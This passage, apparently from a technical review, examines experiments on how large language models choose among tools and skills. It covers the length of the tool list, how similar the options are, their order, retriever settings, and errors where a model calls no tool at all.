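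The retriever passed on only its top result, so the model had no choice to make. The score is therefore essentially recall at 1, meaning that the retriever ranked the right server first 43.13% of the time. The experiment compares a retriever choosing alone with a model choosing alone, and does not measure how accurately the model would choose from five or ten retrieved servers.

The "all servers" list also seems to have been short. Its prompt averaged 2,134 tokens, compared with 1,084 for the prompt with one server. The extra 1,050 tokens would fit about five more definitions of 200 tokens each, or about twenty of 50 tokens. Small models in the HumanMCP experiment scored 98% with ten tools, so a score of 13.62% on a list of this size needs some explanation besides length. Perhaps several of the listed servers could search the web, as the tasks required, but only one counted as correct.

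Gan and Sun describe 20 trials per method and define accuracy as the share of trials in which the model selected the right server. Accuracy over 20 trials must be a multiple of 5%, so it cannot be 13.62%. The reported percentages must come from a larger count or an average that the description of the experiment leaves out, and readers cannot calculate the margin of error without it.

Gan and Sun ran a separate stress test on 20 web-search tasks, varying the number of servers from 1 to 11,100. Success was above 90% with fewer than about 30 servers, patchy from 31 to 70, and rare beyond about 100. Repantis and colleagues cite this as "clear degradation". But Gan and Sun drew the servers from a registry of just over 4,400, which isn't enough for a list of 11,100 unless servers repeat. Even at 50 tokens each, 11,100 definitions would take 555,000 tokens. Gan and Sun also describe the test in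 two incompatible ways. In their setup, the model reads every definition, but in their analysis, they attribute the failures to the retriever's precision. If the second account is right, the test measured the effect of catalogue size on search, and the model may never have seen a long list.

The result covers only one set of web-search tasks and one model from early 2025. In that setting, giving the model only a retriever's first choice worked better than the particular prompt that listed all the servers. This is a reasonable argument for trying retrieval, but it doesn't establish how much accuracy a model loses per added tool, or that problems start at 30 or 100 tools.

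### More tools or more text?

In LongFuncEval, the number of tokens rose almost in proportion to the number of tools, at a little over 160 tokens per tool. Separating their effects requires an experiment that adds text without adding more tools to choose from.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested models on arithmetic, exam questions and programming tasks. They put the facts needed for a task at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 blank spaces in between. At that length, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B lost at least 7 points on every task, and Llama lost 48 points on adding up three numbers from a list of fifty. Larger commercial models of the time generally lost less. GPT-4o lost between 0 and 7 points, and Gemini 2.0 lost at most 4 and gained 6 on one set of problems. A Claude model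 lost 68 points on exam questions but 6 or fewer on everything else.

In another version, Du and colleagues blocked the two small models from attending to the filler. Accuracy still fell, by between 8 and 50 points with 30,000 blocked tokens. This counts against the theory that long prompts do harm by spreading attention thinly, because a blocked token receives no attention. The blocked tokens did still separate the facts from the question, but that distance can't fully explain the drop either. When they moved the facts next to the question and put the spaces before both, Llama lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17. They suspect that models are trained too little on text that far into a prompt.

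So length alone can hurt performance, at least in small models from 2024. However, none of these tasks involved choosing a tool, and 30,000 tokens is equivalent to more than 180 tools in LongFuncEval. The results are only weak evidence that length alone would hurt a model choosing from 10 or 20 tools with ordinary definitions.

Kate and colleagues ran a test that comes closer to a length control for tool calling. They lengthened the conversation before the request from 10,000 tokens to 80,000, and the correct call depended on a fact from early in that conversation. When the user had stated the fact, Llama 3.1 70B scored between 96% and 99% at every length. The same model fell to 22% with 741 tools. That tool list was longer than the conversations, at 120,000 tokens, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a long prompt alone didn't stop this model from making a correct call. When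 the fact came from an earlier tool result instead, Llama's score fell from 38% to 19%, and ToolACE-8B's from 91% to 29%. The effect of length seems to depend heavily on what the extra text contains and what the model has to find in it.

*Looking Is Not Picking* (2026) also casts doubt on the attention theory. It examined requests on which models with 3 to 32 billion parameters called the wrong tool. In 80% of these failures, the model had paid more attention to the right tool's definition than to any other, compared with 21% expected by chance. Moving or repeating that definition in the prompt fixed at most 23% of the errors, while strengthening its influence inside the model fixed 59% to 91%. The models had mostly found the right tool but failed to call it. However, a chance level of 21% implies lists of about five tools, so attention could still be a problem in much longer lists.

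A long list can also make a model less likely to use tools at all. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) tests agents that can either operate a computer's screen or call tools. On tasks where tools help, listing all 158 tools instead of a filtered selection reduced accuracy from 24.9% to 18.0% and the rate of tool use from 20.4% to 12.4%. The full list could only have improved recall, so the extra tools seem to have done real harm. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern at Alibaba, where no-call errors rose from 8% to 19% as the list grew. It is unclear in both cases whether the number of tools or the amount of text caused the effect.

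### The order of the list

Adding tools also changes the right tool's position in the list. In LongFuncEval, position mattered more as the lists got longer. With 417 tools or more, ToolACE-8B, BitAgent-8B and Llama 3.1 70B tended to do better when the right tool came late, close to the user's request. Granite did worst when the right tool was in the middle. With 741 tools, ToolACE-8B's accuracy on written requests ranged from 28% to 71% depending only on position, a bigger difference than many experiments find between short and long lists. An experiment that always put the right tool first would give misleading results for such a model.

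In short lists, order matters most when the tools are otherwise hard to tell apart. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) gave GPT-4.1 two identical tools, and it correctly used the first on 80.2% of requests and the second on 13.6%. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), two small OpenAI models chose the first of two identical listings 72 points more often than the second, although some other comparisons favoured the second. *BiasBusters* (2025) found that order had a weaker effect on GPT-3.5, whose preference for particular tools among equivalent ones mattered more.

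A useful difference between tools can outweigh their order in the list. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026), five models placing an order chose the first of two equivalent tools in 92% to 100% of trials when only the names of the tools or their servers differed. When one tool had a clearer set of arguments, the GPT model chose it 97% of the time and picked the first-listed tool only about half the time. Position may hardly matter when just one tool fits the request. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reordered a list of 15 tools in five ways, and instruction-tuned models with at least 4 billion parameters stayed near 100% accuracy in every position.

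Retrievers usually list their best match first. That order would be a poor choice in a list of 417 tools for the three models that did better with the right tool near the end. Kate and colleagues didn't test lists short enough to show whether the order matters with 10 or 20 tools.

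## Experiments that separate the number of options from their similarity

A random list of several hundred tools usually includes a few that resemble the right one. If accuracy falls as such a list grows, the cause could be the number of options or just those few similar tools. To tell which, a researcher has to change how similar the options are while keeping their number fixed, or the reverse. Most experiments that do this use skills (packaged instructions) rather than tools. The agent normally sees only a skill's name and short description before opening it, so choosing a skill is much like choosing a tool.

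### Two hundred synthetic skills

According to *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of skill libraries, the clearest controlled test of library size is a January 2026 experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Each library held 5 to 200 skills drawn at random from a pool of 200 artificial ones, such as adding up numbers, writing an email or extracting names. The pool had 40 categories, each with five versions that differed in how specific they were. Templates produced tasks for the skills in each library, and the model had to answer with only the ID of the right skill.

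Each library had its own tasks, so the requests changed as the list grew. But the skills behind the tasks were drawn at random at every size, so the tasks for large libraries shouldn't have been inherently harder. The composition effect therefore probably explains little of the result.

Both models scored above 90% with up to 20 skills and about 20% with 200. This curve fits the scores closely:

```
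accuracy ≈ α / (1 + (n / κ)^γ)
```

Here n is the number of skills, α is the accuracy in a very small library (about 0.97 for both models), κ is the library size at which accuracy has halved, and γ controls how steeply it falls. In the best fit, κ was 92 for GPT-4o-mini and 84 for GPT-4o, and γ was 1.72 and 1.56 respectively.

In the paper's own curve for GPT-4o-mini, accuracy declines gradually as the library grows. Each extra skill lowers accuracy by about 0.35 points at 10 skills and by about 0.65 points at around 42, where the decline is fastest. The library has to grow thirteenfold, from about 26 skills to about 330, for accuracy to fall from 90% of its starting level to 10%. The paper nevertheless calls this a phase transition, in which accuracy stays stable up to a critical library size and then drops sharply, much as people fail when they have to hold too many things in mind. "Threshold"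 would be a fair description if γ were 10, because a 55% increase in library size would then be enough to produce the same fall.

The value of κ does not show that there is a threshold either, since any curve that falls far enough has a halfway point. The paper warns that the decline starts well before κ, but also advises developers to treat 50 to 100 skills as the capacity of these models. On the fitted curve, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy is already down to 72% at 50 skills.

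There may be a simpler explanation for the decline. Suppose a model always finds the right category but can't tell its versions apart, so it guesses among those in the library. Its expected accuracy is then the number of categories in the library divided by the number of skills. With all 200 skills, that is 40 divided by 200, or 20%, which is about what both models scored. Smaller libraries contain fewer versions of each skill, so guessing works better:

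| Skills in the library | Guessing within the right category | Fitted curves for the two models |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 83% | 88–90% |
| 50 | 61% | 67–72% |
| 100 | 39% | 42–45% |
| 200 | 20% | 20% |

A model that chose between versions slightly better than chance would produce much the same curve, even if it had no trouble with long lists. This is only a possibility, since the tasks were supposed to make the right version clear, but it makes the experiment weak evidence for a limit on the number of options a model can handle.

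Citations of experiments on list length are sometimes inaccurate. *Dynamic Agent Skills* describes this experiment as a test of how performance declines between 64 and 128 skills. The experiment tested neither size, and its fitted curves show accuracy already down to about 60% at 64 skills. *More Skills, Worse Agents?* (Song and Wei, 2026) cites Gan and Sun for a fall from above 90% with fewer than 30 tools to 13.6% with 11,100, which combines two separate experiments into one trend.

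### The same number of options, with and without look-alikes

A second test in the January experiment is more informative. With 20 clearly different skills, both models picked the right one every time. When the library instead held ten skills and one look-alike for each, accuracy fell by 18 to 30 points, although there were still 20 skills to choose from. With two look-alikes for each of the ten skills, GPT-4o scored 70%. GPT-4o-mini scored 37%, hardly better than picking at random among the three similar skills.

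Similarity alone can therefore cause large losses. The test doesn't show that the number of options is harmless, because its largest library without look-alikes had only 20 skills.

It is less clear how serious the errors were. According to the main text, each look-alike performed a different operation. For example, the look-alike of a skill for adding numbers might average them. However, the appendix gives "Compute Total" and "Sum Numbers" as look-alikes of "Calculate Sum", and all three add numbers. If the tests used look-alikes like these, many of the picks scored as wrong would have done the job.

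Another part of the experiment varied the length of each skill's instructions in the prompt, using about 30, 100 or 300 tokens per skill in libraries of 10 to 150 skills. Accuracy was much the same at all three lengths. With 150 skills, the instructions ranged from roughly 4,500 to 45,000 tokens in total. If long prompts caused selection errors by spreading attention thinly, ten times as much text should have noticeably lowered accuracy.

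This tests prompt length more directly than adding blank spaces or lengthening a conversation, because the model chose from the same number of skills each time. However, each condition had only three runs, and the instructions came from templates, which may be easier for a model to skip than the varied text of real tool definitions.

In the last test, the model chose in two steps, first a category and then a skill within it. The libraries contained up to 120 skills in groups of three near-synonyms. With 60 skills or more, choosing in steps raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from about 45% to about 84%, and GPT-4o's from about 63% to 72%.

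Choosing a category first worked surprisingly well, given that it removes the distant options but leaves the near-synonyms, which should be the hardest to tell apart. In the example prompt, the right skill comes first in the final list of three. If that was the order throughout, a model that tended to pick the first option would have scored higher. A fair test would shuffle the final list.

### Close rivals among functions and real skills

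Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025), in *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, tested the effect of related tools by adding them to the lists for 200 requests from BFCL. For each request, one language model wrote similar requests that asked for something different, and another wrote a function to serve each of them. If the original request was for the most points a player had scored in a single NBA game, for example, a new function might return the most points in a career. They removed any new function that closely matched the original. The average list grew from 2.7 functions to 5.6.

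All nine models did worse on the same requests. Qwen2.5-72B lost the least, falling from 97.5% to 96.5%, and the small Granite 3.1 8B lost the most, falling from 94.5% to 87.0%. GPT-4o-mini went from 92.5% to 87.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 91.5% to 89.0%. (The scores printed for Claude 3.5 Haiku are the same as GPT-4o-mini's and don't match the percentage drop beside them, so they may be a copying error.)

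Depending on the model, calls to the wrong function made up 23% to 56% of the failures, and wrong arguments for the right function made up 23% to 71%. Some models also made two calls where one was enough. Extra tools can therefore cause mistakes that selection accuracy doesn't measure.

Not every failure was a clear mistake. When asked for Manchester United's position in the Premier League, one model called a function that returns the whole table, which would have included the answer, instead of one that returns a single team's position. Some models also got requests wrong with the short list but right with the longer one. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor attribute this to randomness in the models' output.

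The experiment did not test adding three unrelated functions, so by itself it can't separate the effect of similarity from the effect of number. But three extra functions lengthen the list very little, and Patel and colleagues found only a small average loss even when unrelated functions brought the list to 128.

In *SkillCoach*, Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison with newer models and real skill documents. They kept the number of distractors at 50 and changed only the distractors' similarity to the right skills. Because some tasks needed several skills, they scored models by F1, which is 1 when a model picks exactly the right set and falls if it misses a skill or adds a wrong one.

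| Model | F1 with 50 unrelated skills | F1 with 50 very similar skills |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.70 | 0.46 |

Less similar skills from the same field as the task did moderate harm. This is the best evidence that very similar skills still mislead strong models, although a fall in F1 doesn't show whether a model chose the wrong skill or added an extra one to the right one.

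The difference matters because an extra skill may do no harm. In a separate test, Zhu and colleagues had agents carry out whole tasks, first with only the right skills and then with five distractors added, three of them similar to the right ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's selection score fell from 98 to 78 out of 100, but its task completion rate fell only from 72% to 70%. Claude Opus 4.7's selection score fell by 10 points and its completion rate by 8, while both measures fell by 4 points for GPT-5.5. The selection score of the small Qwen3.5-9B fell from 92 to 44.

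### Libraries of up to 50,000 skills

Zhu and colleagues also enlarged the library until the models failed, and recorded two library sizes for each model. The "degradation boundary" was the size at which F1 had fallen by at least 0.10 from its level without distractors and didn't recover in larger libraries. "Collapse" was generally the size at which the model found none of the right skills on 80% of tasks.

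| Model | Distractors at degradation | Distractors at collapse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26–27 | 6,400–6,500 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45–46 | 35,000–35,500 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55–56 | none up to 50,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 194–195 | none up to 50,000 |

Kimi K2.6 collapsed at 20,000 to 21,250 distractors, but it had done poorly even with none, so its earlier decline is hard to interpret. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did not collapse by Zhu and colleagues' definition, but with 50,000 distractors, GPT-5.5 found none of the right skills on 60% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 found none on 40%.

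These sizes look more exact than they are. Any curve that declines steadily will fall 0.10 below its starting point, so a degradation boundary isn't a sign that something changes at that size. The rates reported for the largest libraries are all multiples of 10%, as they would be with just ten tasks. If there were only ten, the result of one task could move the boundary.

The models could list and search the library and open individual documents before answering, and they didn't read all 50,000 descriptions in one prompt. The experiment therefore varied the size of the catalogue, and a model could fail because its searches never found the right skill. Claude Opus 4.7's boundary of 195 doesn't show how many tool definitions a developer can put in a prompt.

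### When the model picks nothing

In the January experiment, the model had to name a skill, so its only possible error was naming the wrong one. In normal use, an agent can also ignore the list and work without a skill. In tests that allow this, naming the wrong skill is not the main error.

Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL-USE*, ran agents in Claude Code, an Anthropic program that lets a model read files, run commands and open skills. They installed 1, 10, 20 or 30 skills, always including the right one and choosing the rest at random. Performance fell mostly between 1 skill and 10, especially for weaker models, and changed little after that.

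With 10 or more skills, almost all the failures were no-call errors, in which the agent never opened a skill. It opened a wrong one in at most a few percent of runs, mostly when that skill had a broad description, such as one for software architecture. Han and colleagues add that Qwen3.6-Max tends to open skills late, so a turn limit may have ended some of its runs before it opened one. Xu and colleagues similarly found that models given tools used up their token limit before making a call.

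Larger libraries may still hurt performance, despite the levelling off after 10 skills. Song and Wei, of the software company Databricks, tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with up to 202 skills. They chose tasks for which a particular skill had been shown to help, and ran them first with only the helpful skills and then with larger libraries.

| Skills in the library | Opened only helpful skills | Opened at least one other skill | Opened none |
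|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful skills only | 88.0% | 0% | 12.0% |
| 52 | 80.3% | 3.7% | 16.1% |
| 102 | 64.4% | 7.3% | 28.3% |
| 202 | 52.6% | 8.9% | 38.5% |

Here, most of the increase in no-call errors came after 52 skills, well beyond the largest library that Han and colleagues tried. Wrong picks also became more common, but much more slowly. On a task about counting coins in a Mario video, though, the agents made the same wrong pick in all 26 runs, opening a skill for extracting video frames that sounded like a better match than the helpful one.

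The share of tasks completed fell by 21 percentage points between the smallest library and the largest. Song and Wei attribute 14 points of this loss to agents opening the wrong skills or none, and the other 7 to agents doing worse after the same kind of choice, perhaps because the prompt was longer. They conclude that selection is the main problem.

The evidence that selection matters is good, since the 95% confidence interval for its share of the loss runs from 6 to 26 points. The evidence that longer prompts do harm is much weaker. Its interval runs from −13 to 25 points, so longer prompts might have had no effect or might account for the entire loss. The split may also understate the effect of longer prompts, because it compares runs in which the agent opened only helpful skills, and with 202 skills those may be the easier runs.

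Agents probably skip skills more readily than tools because they can often complete a task without a skill. A coding agent can write a report without using its report-writing skill, but an agent can't look up a bank balance without calling a tool. The rates in the table may therefore overstate the problem for ordinary tools. However, no-call errors with tools can also increase when the list is longer, as they did at Alibaba.

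The program around the model also matters a great deal. Han and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6-Max opened the right skill on only 32% to 45% of tasks in Claude Code, but on 65% to 71% in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. GPT-5.5 opened the right skill on 97% in both. A high rate of no-call errors may therefore mean that a model doesn't work well with a particular program, and shortening the list may not be the best remedy.

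In Codex, placing the full text of a skill in the prompt also led models to use it more often. The gains were largest for models that had often ignored the skill, and for skills with abstract names. Once a model had started using a skill, it followed the instructions about equally well whether or not the full text had been placed in the prompt. These models seem to have had trouble recognizing from a short description that a skill applied. Better descriptions might fix this without removing anything from the list.

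Pushing a model to use skills more often can also lead it to use them when they aren't needed. Han and colleagues wrote 53 tasks that touched on the subject of a skill but didn't require it. The models that were best at using skills when they applied tended to be worse at leaving them alone on these tasks. The Claude Opus models and GPT-5.5 accounted for most of the needless use. A test in which every task has a correct skill can't detect this error.

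### Is there a switch for calling tools?

No-call errors may occur because a model decides whether to call any tool separately from deciding which one. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of such a decision inside seven models with 4 to 24 billion parameters. The study used pairs of coding requests that differed in a single verb. The model began a tool call when asked to "write" a function but answered in text when asked to "discuss" it.

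For 300 such pairs, they recorded the model's internal activations just before it produced its first token, and averaged the difference between the two versions. They call the resulting list of numbers the tool-call vector. In a separate set of requests, adding this vector to Qwen3-8B's activations turned every text answer into a tool call, and subtracting it stopped every call. It worked less reliably in customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools, where adding it produced a call on 70% of turns that would otherwise have been text, and subtracting it stopped 37% of calls.

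Gong and colleagues also found that the rest of the prompt, mainly the instructions on how to format a call, makes the model tend to call a tool. Verbs such as "discuss" then suppress this tendency. A plausible guess is that a long list of tools suppresses it too.

But the experiments don't test this. Gong and colleagues didn't lengthen the list while keeping the request the same, and they didn't check whether the model called the right tool. The vector also fits the skill experiments poorly, because an agent that ignores a skill usually keeps calling other tools to read files and run commands. It is still inclined to call tools but fails to open one particular document. A direct test would repeat the same request with 10, 50 and 200 tools and measure whether the activations move along the vector as no-call errors increase.

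### Do the newest models still make these errors?

Together, these experiments suggest that options similar to the correct one mainly cause wrong picks and wrong arguments, while longer lists mainly lead agents to pick nothing if they have another way to do the task. It is uncertain how far this applies to the newest models, because the strongest models in the skill experiments, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, are no longer the best available.

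Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol handled the long lists of similar tools in Xu and colleagues' office tasks. They may be better at telling similar tools apart than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but the tests also differed. Xu and colleagues' prompt explained how to choose between the tools, while the skills that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 chose wrongly came from public collections and weren't written to be told apart. To find out which difference matters, a researcher could give the newest models the same similar tools with and without the explanation.

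## Experiments that vary the number of retrieved tools

In a deployed system, the wrong tools on the list are those the retriever ranked highly for the request. The most direct experiment therefore keeps the catalogue, ranking and requests fixed and varies only the list length, k.

This brings back the composition effect, because a longer list includes the right tool for more requests. But counting the requests gained and lost shows how much of a fall in selection accuracy it could explain.

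### Alibaba's sweep from 5 to 50 tools

Li and colleagues tested eight list lengths, from 5 to 50 tools, using their hybrid search (embeddings plus BM25) on 3,616 Alibaba Cloud tools. They probably used Qwen3.6-Plus, the model in their main comparison. The last two columns below convert their percentages into counts out of a hypothetical 1,000 requests.

| Tools listed | Recall | Selection accuracy | End-to-end accuracy | Right tool listed, per 1,000 | Right picks, per 1,000 |
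|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86.4% | 87.6% | 75.7% | 864 | 757 |
| 15 | 98.2% | 82.9% | 81.4% | 982 | 814 |
| 50 | 98.8% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 988 | 800 |

Selection accuracy falls by almost five points between 5 tools and 15, but this could have happened without any distraction from the extra tools. The longer list includes the right tool for 118 more requests, and the model makes 57 more correct picks. The percentages would be as reported if the model still got right all 757 requests it had got right with 5 tools, plus 57 of the 118 new ones. At the other extreme, it could have got all 118 new requests right and 61 fewer of the old ones.

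Going from 15 tools to 50, by contrast, adds the right tool to the list for only 6 more requests, and the model makes 14 fewer right picks. If the model had failed on all six new requests and nothing else had changed, selection accuracy would have fallen only to 82.4%, but it fell to 81.0%. So among the requests that already had the right tool in the list of 15, at least 14 more went from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

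It is less certain that the longer list caused the 1.4-point fall. Li and colleagues don't give the number of requests, and some answers would change between runs even with the same list. Suppose there were 1,000 requests and 50 answers changed, 32 for the worse and 18 for the better. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time. If 100 answers changed, 57 for the worse and 43 for the better, the figure would be about 19%. With 5,000 requests, the same fall would be convincing whether 5% or 10% of the answers changed.

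The 15-tool list's score is probably a little too high, because it was the highest of eight noisy scores. In a second sweep, on 480 APIs from ToolBench, 15 tools gave an end-to-end accuracy of 94.4%. Another length scored up to a percentage point higher, a gap that Li and colleagues treat as statistical noise. They report no check of whether the 1.4-point gap on Alibaba's own tools is also noise.

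The sweep is therefore good evidence that five tools were too few for this system, but weak evidence that 50 were too many.

### Three retrievers, each listing 15 tools

Another Alibaba experiment helps to show how hard the newly listed requests are. Li and colleagues kept the list at 15 tools and changed the retriever. They report how often the model picked the right tool, apparently across all requests, since the figure for hybrid search (81.6%) almost matches the end-to-end accuracy in the sweep (81.4%). Dividing each retriever's figure by its recall gives the selection accuracy.

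| Retriever | Recall at 15 | End-to-end accuracy | Selection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ToolBench by Qin and colleagues | 78.6% | 70.6% | 90% |
| General-purpose embeddings | 83.1% | 72.1% | 87% |
| Hybrid search | 98.2% | 81.6% | 83% |

As in Laddha and colleagues' comparison of retrievers, selection accuracy falls as the retriever improves. Here it falls by seven points, even though the list never gets longer. A developer who compared these systems by selection accuracy alone would choose the worst one.

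Hybrid search listed the right tool for 15 to 20 more requests per hundred than the two weaker retrievers did, and the number of requests for which the model picked the right tool rose by 56% to 63% of that increase. The additional requests seem to be harder for the model as well as for the weaker retrievers, though hybrid search may also have listed wrong tools that were easier to mistake for the right one.

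If the model did equally well on the 118 requests that the sweep added between 5 and 15 tools, it got about 66 to 74 of them right. Correct picks rose by only 57, which implies a net loss of about 9 to 17 correct picks per 1,000 requests among the rest. This estimate is rough because the lists differed in more than the requests they served, but it suggests that the composition effect accounts for most of the fall in selection accuracy between 5 and 15 tools.

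### Listing every tool, and what a longer list costs

For comparison, Li and colleagues also tried listing every tool in the prompt. On ToolBench, the model then picked the right tool 92.4% of the time from a catalogue of 15 and 78.2% of the time from a catalogue of 640. With 640 tools, every retriever they tried did better than the full list. On Alibaba's tools, the full list no longer fitted into the prompt once the catalogue reached 752.

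A full list always includes the right tool, so missing tools can't explain the 14-point fall on ToolBench. The requests may have changed, however, since a catalogue of 15 tools can serve only requests for those tools, and Li and colleagues don't say whether they used the same requests throughout. In the sweep, the 15 best matches out of 480 APIs gave an accuracy of 94.4%, compared with 92.4% for a catalogue of just 15. The best matches should have been harder to tell apart, so the requests in the two tests probably differed.

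Li and colleagues saw more wrong picks and badly formed calls as they listed more cloud tools, along with the rise in no-call errors described earlier. These failures occurred when every tool was listed, so they don't show that no-call errors would also rise as the number of retrieved tools went from 15 to 50.

The effect on time and token use is much clearer. The table shows how long an agent running Qwen3-Plus took from asking the gateway for tools to making its call, and how many tokens it used.

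| Tools listed | Average time | Time for the slowest 5% of requests | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6.2 seconds | 12.4 seconds or more | 21,000 |
| 30 | 8.3 seconds | 14.9 seconds or more | 40,000 |
| 60 | 14.4 seconds | 21.1 seconds or more | 80,000 |
| All 372 | 55.7 seconds | 60.0 seconds or more | 506,000 |

The search took about a quarter of a second regardless of list length, so the model accounted for nearly all of this time. Doubling the list from 15 tools to 30 added about two seconds and 18,000 tokens to each request. In the sweep, going beyond 15 could have raised recall by at most 0.6 points, so the added time and tokens are a better reason for Alibaba to stop at 15 than the small difference in accuracy.

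The tokens matter more when the model is more expensive. For a networking task with 60 tools listed and about ten rounds of tool selection, Li and colleagues estimated a cost of $1.00 with Claude Opus 4.5, $0.09 with GPT-5.2 and $0.06 with Gemini 3 Flash. These estimates include the discount that providers give for repeated prompts.

### Longer results for a model that searches several times

In *ToolSearcher*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2026) varied the list length for a model that runs its own searches. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train the small model Qwen3-4B to search a catalogue of more than 16,000 APIs. The model could search up to eight times per request before naming the APIs it would use. Each search returned five APIs during training and 5, 10, 20 or 40 in this test.

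The table gives F1 scores for the set of APIs that the model named. Every row is for the same small model, trained by a different method.

| Training method | 5 per search | 10 per search | 20 per search | 40 per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSearcher | 0.531 | 0.535 | 0.540 | 0.412 |
| GDPO | 0.518 | 0.525 | 0.529 | 0.382 |
| Search-R1 | 0.505 | 0.519 | 0.526 | 0.391 |
| GSPO | 0.473 | 0.493 | 0.524 | 0.393 |
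| MARAG-R1 | 0.465 | 0.475 | 0.482 | 0.352 |

Lengthening the list of results up to 20 APIs produced mostly small gains. Dai and colleagues ran each test only once, but all five models improved at every step. ToolSearcher named exactly the right set of APIs on 35.3% of requests, up from 31.6%.

Every model did much worse at 40 APIs per search. The drop can't come from a change in which requests were scored, because F1 covers all 765 test requests, including those for which the search never found the right APIs. The models' training with five results at a time can't be the only cause either, since the score of the untrained Qwen3-4B also halved between 20 and 40 APIs, from 0.382 to 0.189.

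Dai and colleagues suggest that the extra APIs distracted the models, but the sharp fall may come from missing text. In their main tests, they cut off the results of each search at 4,096 tokens. If they kept that limit here, 40 APIs would have had about 100 tokens each, roughly the length of the short definition of `calculate_triangle_area`, and longer definitions would have pushed some APIs off the end. The model's whole response, including the search results, also had a limit of 30,000 tokens, which eight full searches would exceed. A rerun with higher limits would show whether missing text caused the fall.

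The scoring also puts longer results at a disadvantage. One test request is for diving sites in Thailand and top-tier places to stay nearby. A single search returned two functions called `get_top_tier_stays_filter`, one from the package `airbnb_v2` and the other from `airbnb_search`, but only the first counts as correct. The more APIs a search returns, the more often a model will have to choose between near-duplicates like these.

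The size of the catalogue mattered more than any change in the number of results between 5 and 20. ToolSearcher's F1 fell from 0.700 with a catalogue of 4,000 APIs to 0.651 with 8,000 and 0.531 with the full catalogue.

### Five tools against all 128

The right tool often depends on what the agent has just done. *TRACER* (Kher, DK and colleagues, 2026) describes a retriever built at Microsoft that stores the sequences of calls from past successful runs in a tree. When an agent has looked up a customer and opened an order, for example, TRACER finds that sequence in the tree and takes the tools that came next as its candidates. It ranks them by how often they came next and by how closely the current conversation resembles the earlier ones. If it finds no matching sequence, or no candidate stands out, it falls back on an ordinary embedding search of the tool descriptions.

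The main test had 7,128 steps at which the agent had to call one of 128 retail and telecom tools, many of them invented to be easily confused. After each step, Kher and colleagues put the correct call into the conversation whatever the model had chosen, so one mistake couldn't cause another. Their "selection accuracy" counts a correct tool missing from the list as an error, so it is end-to-end accuracy as defined here.

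| Retriever and model | 5 tools | 10 tools | 30 tools | All 128 tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACER, GPT-5.4 | 61.9% | 59.0% | 59.0% | 57.2–57.5% |
| TRACER, GPT-5.4-mini | 58.5% | 55.6% | 54.9% | 54.5–54.7% |
| TRACER, Mistral Large 3 | 64.5% | 62.2% | 61.1% | 60.8–61.2% |
| TRACER, Grok-4 | 59.5% | 58.3% | 58.6% | 59.5–60.4% |
| Embedding search, GPT-5.4 | 27.7% | 34.4% | 50.0% | 57.2–57.5% |

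Three of the four models did better with five tools from TRACER than with the full list, and Grok-4 did about equally well with either. The five-tool list also cut the prompt from about 14,200 tokens to 2,800.

These results are better evidence of harm from longer lists than Alibaba's. A list of 10 tools contains the right ones at least as often as a list of 5, yet all four models made fewer right picks with 10, so they must have failed on some steps that they got right with the shorter list. For GPT-5.4, the net loss was at least 2.9 points. Noise probably doesn't explain this loss, because Kher and colleagues ran the full list several times and GPT-5.4's score varied by only 0.3 points. Grok-4's loss of 1.2 points is less certain, since its full-list score varied by 0.9.

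Longer lists didn't hurt in every catalogue. On a smaller set of 46 retail and telecom tools, GPT-5.4 scored between 69.3% and 69.7% whether TRACER was asked for 5 tools, 30, or a number in between. On 128 functions from BFCL, it scored 68.4% with 5 tools and 69.6% with 30. Some of these lists contained fewer tools than requested, because TRACER offers only tools that have followed the same sequence before.

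TRACER's advantage over the full list may also have little to do with length. The retriever has learned from past runs what agents usually do next, information the model with the full list doesn't get. On steps where one of five specialized order tools was right, GPT-5.4 called the general `get_order_details` 36.4% of the time with the full list and 16.4% of the time with TRACER. It chose `add_gift_message` correctly 77% of the time with TRACER, up from 32% with the full list. Looking up an order before adding a gift message may be harmless, but it counts as wrong in the test because the recorded run did something else. To separate the effect of list length from the effect of this information, a researcher could list all 128 tools and mark the five that TRACER recommends.

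In a more realistic test, Kher and colleagues let the agent continue from its own calls and checked whether it had done what the user asked. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 55.3% of user turns with 5 tools from TRACER, 58.3% with 30, and 58.2% with the full list. After a wrong call, the sequence of calls often had no match in TRACER's tree, and the share of steps without a match rose from 13% to 37%. GPT-5.4 did better with the full list than with TRACER in 8 of the 12 combinations of catalogue and list length. The weaker GPT-5.4-mini still gained about 14 to 15 points from TRACER with the largest catalogue.

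The best list length for GPT-5.4 rose from 5 tools to 30 with the same retriever and catalogue, only because the test now measured completed turns. An agent that has made a mistake needs tools outside the usual sequence.

### When listing every tool works better

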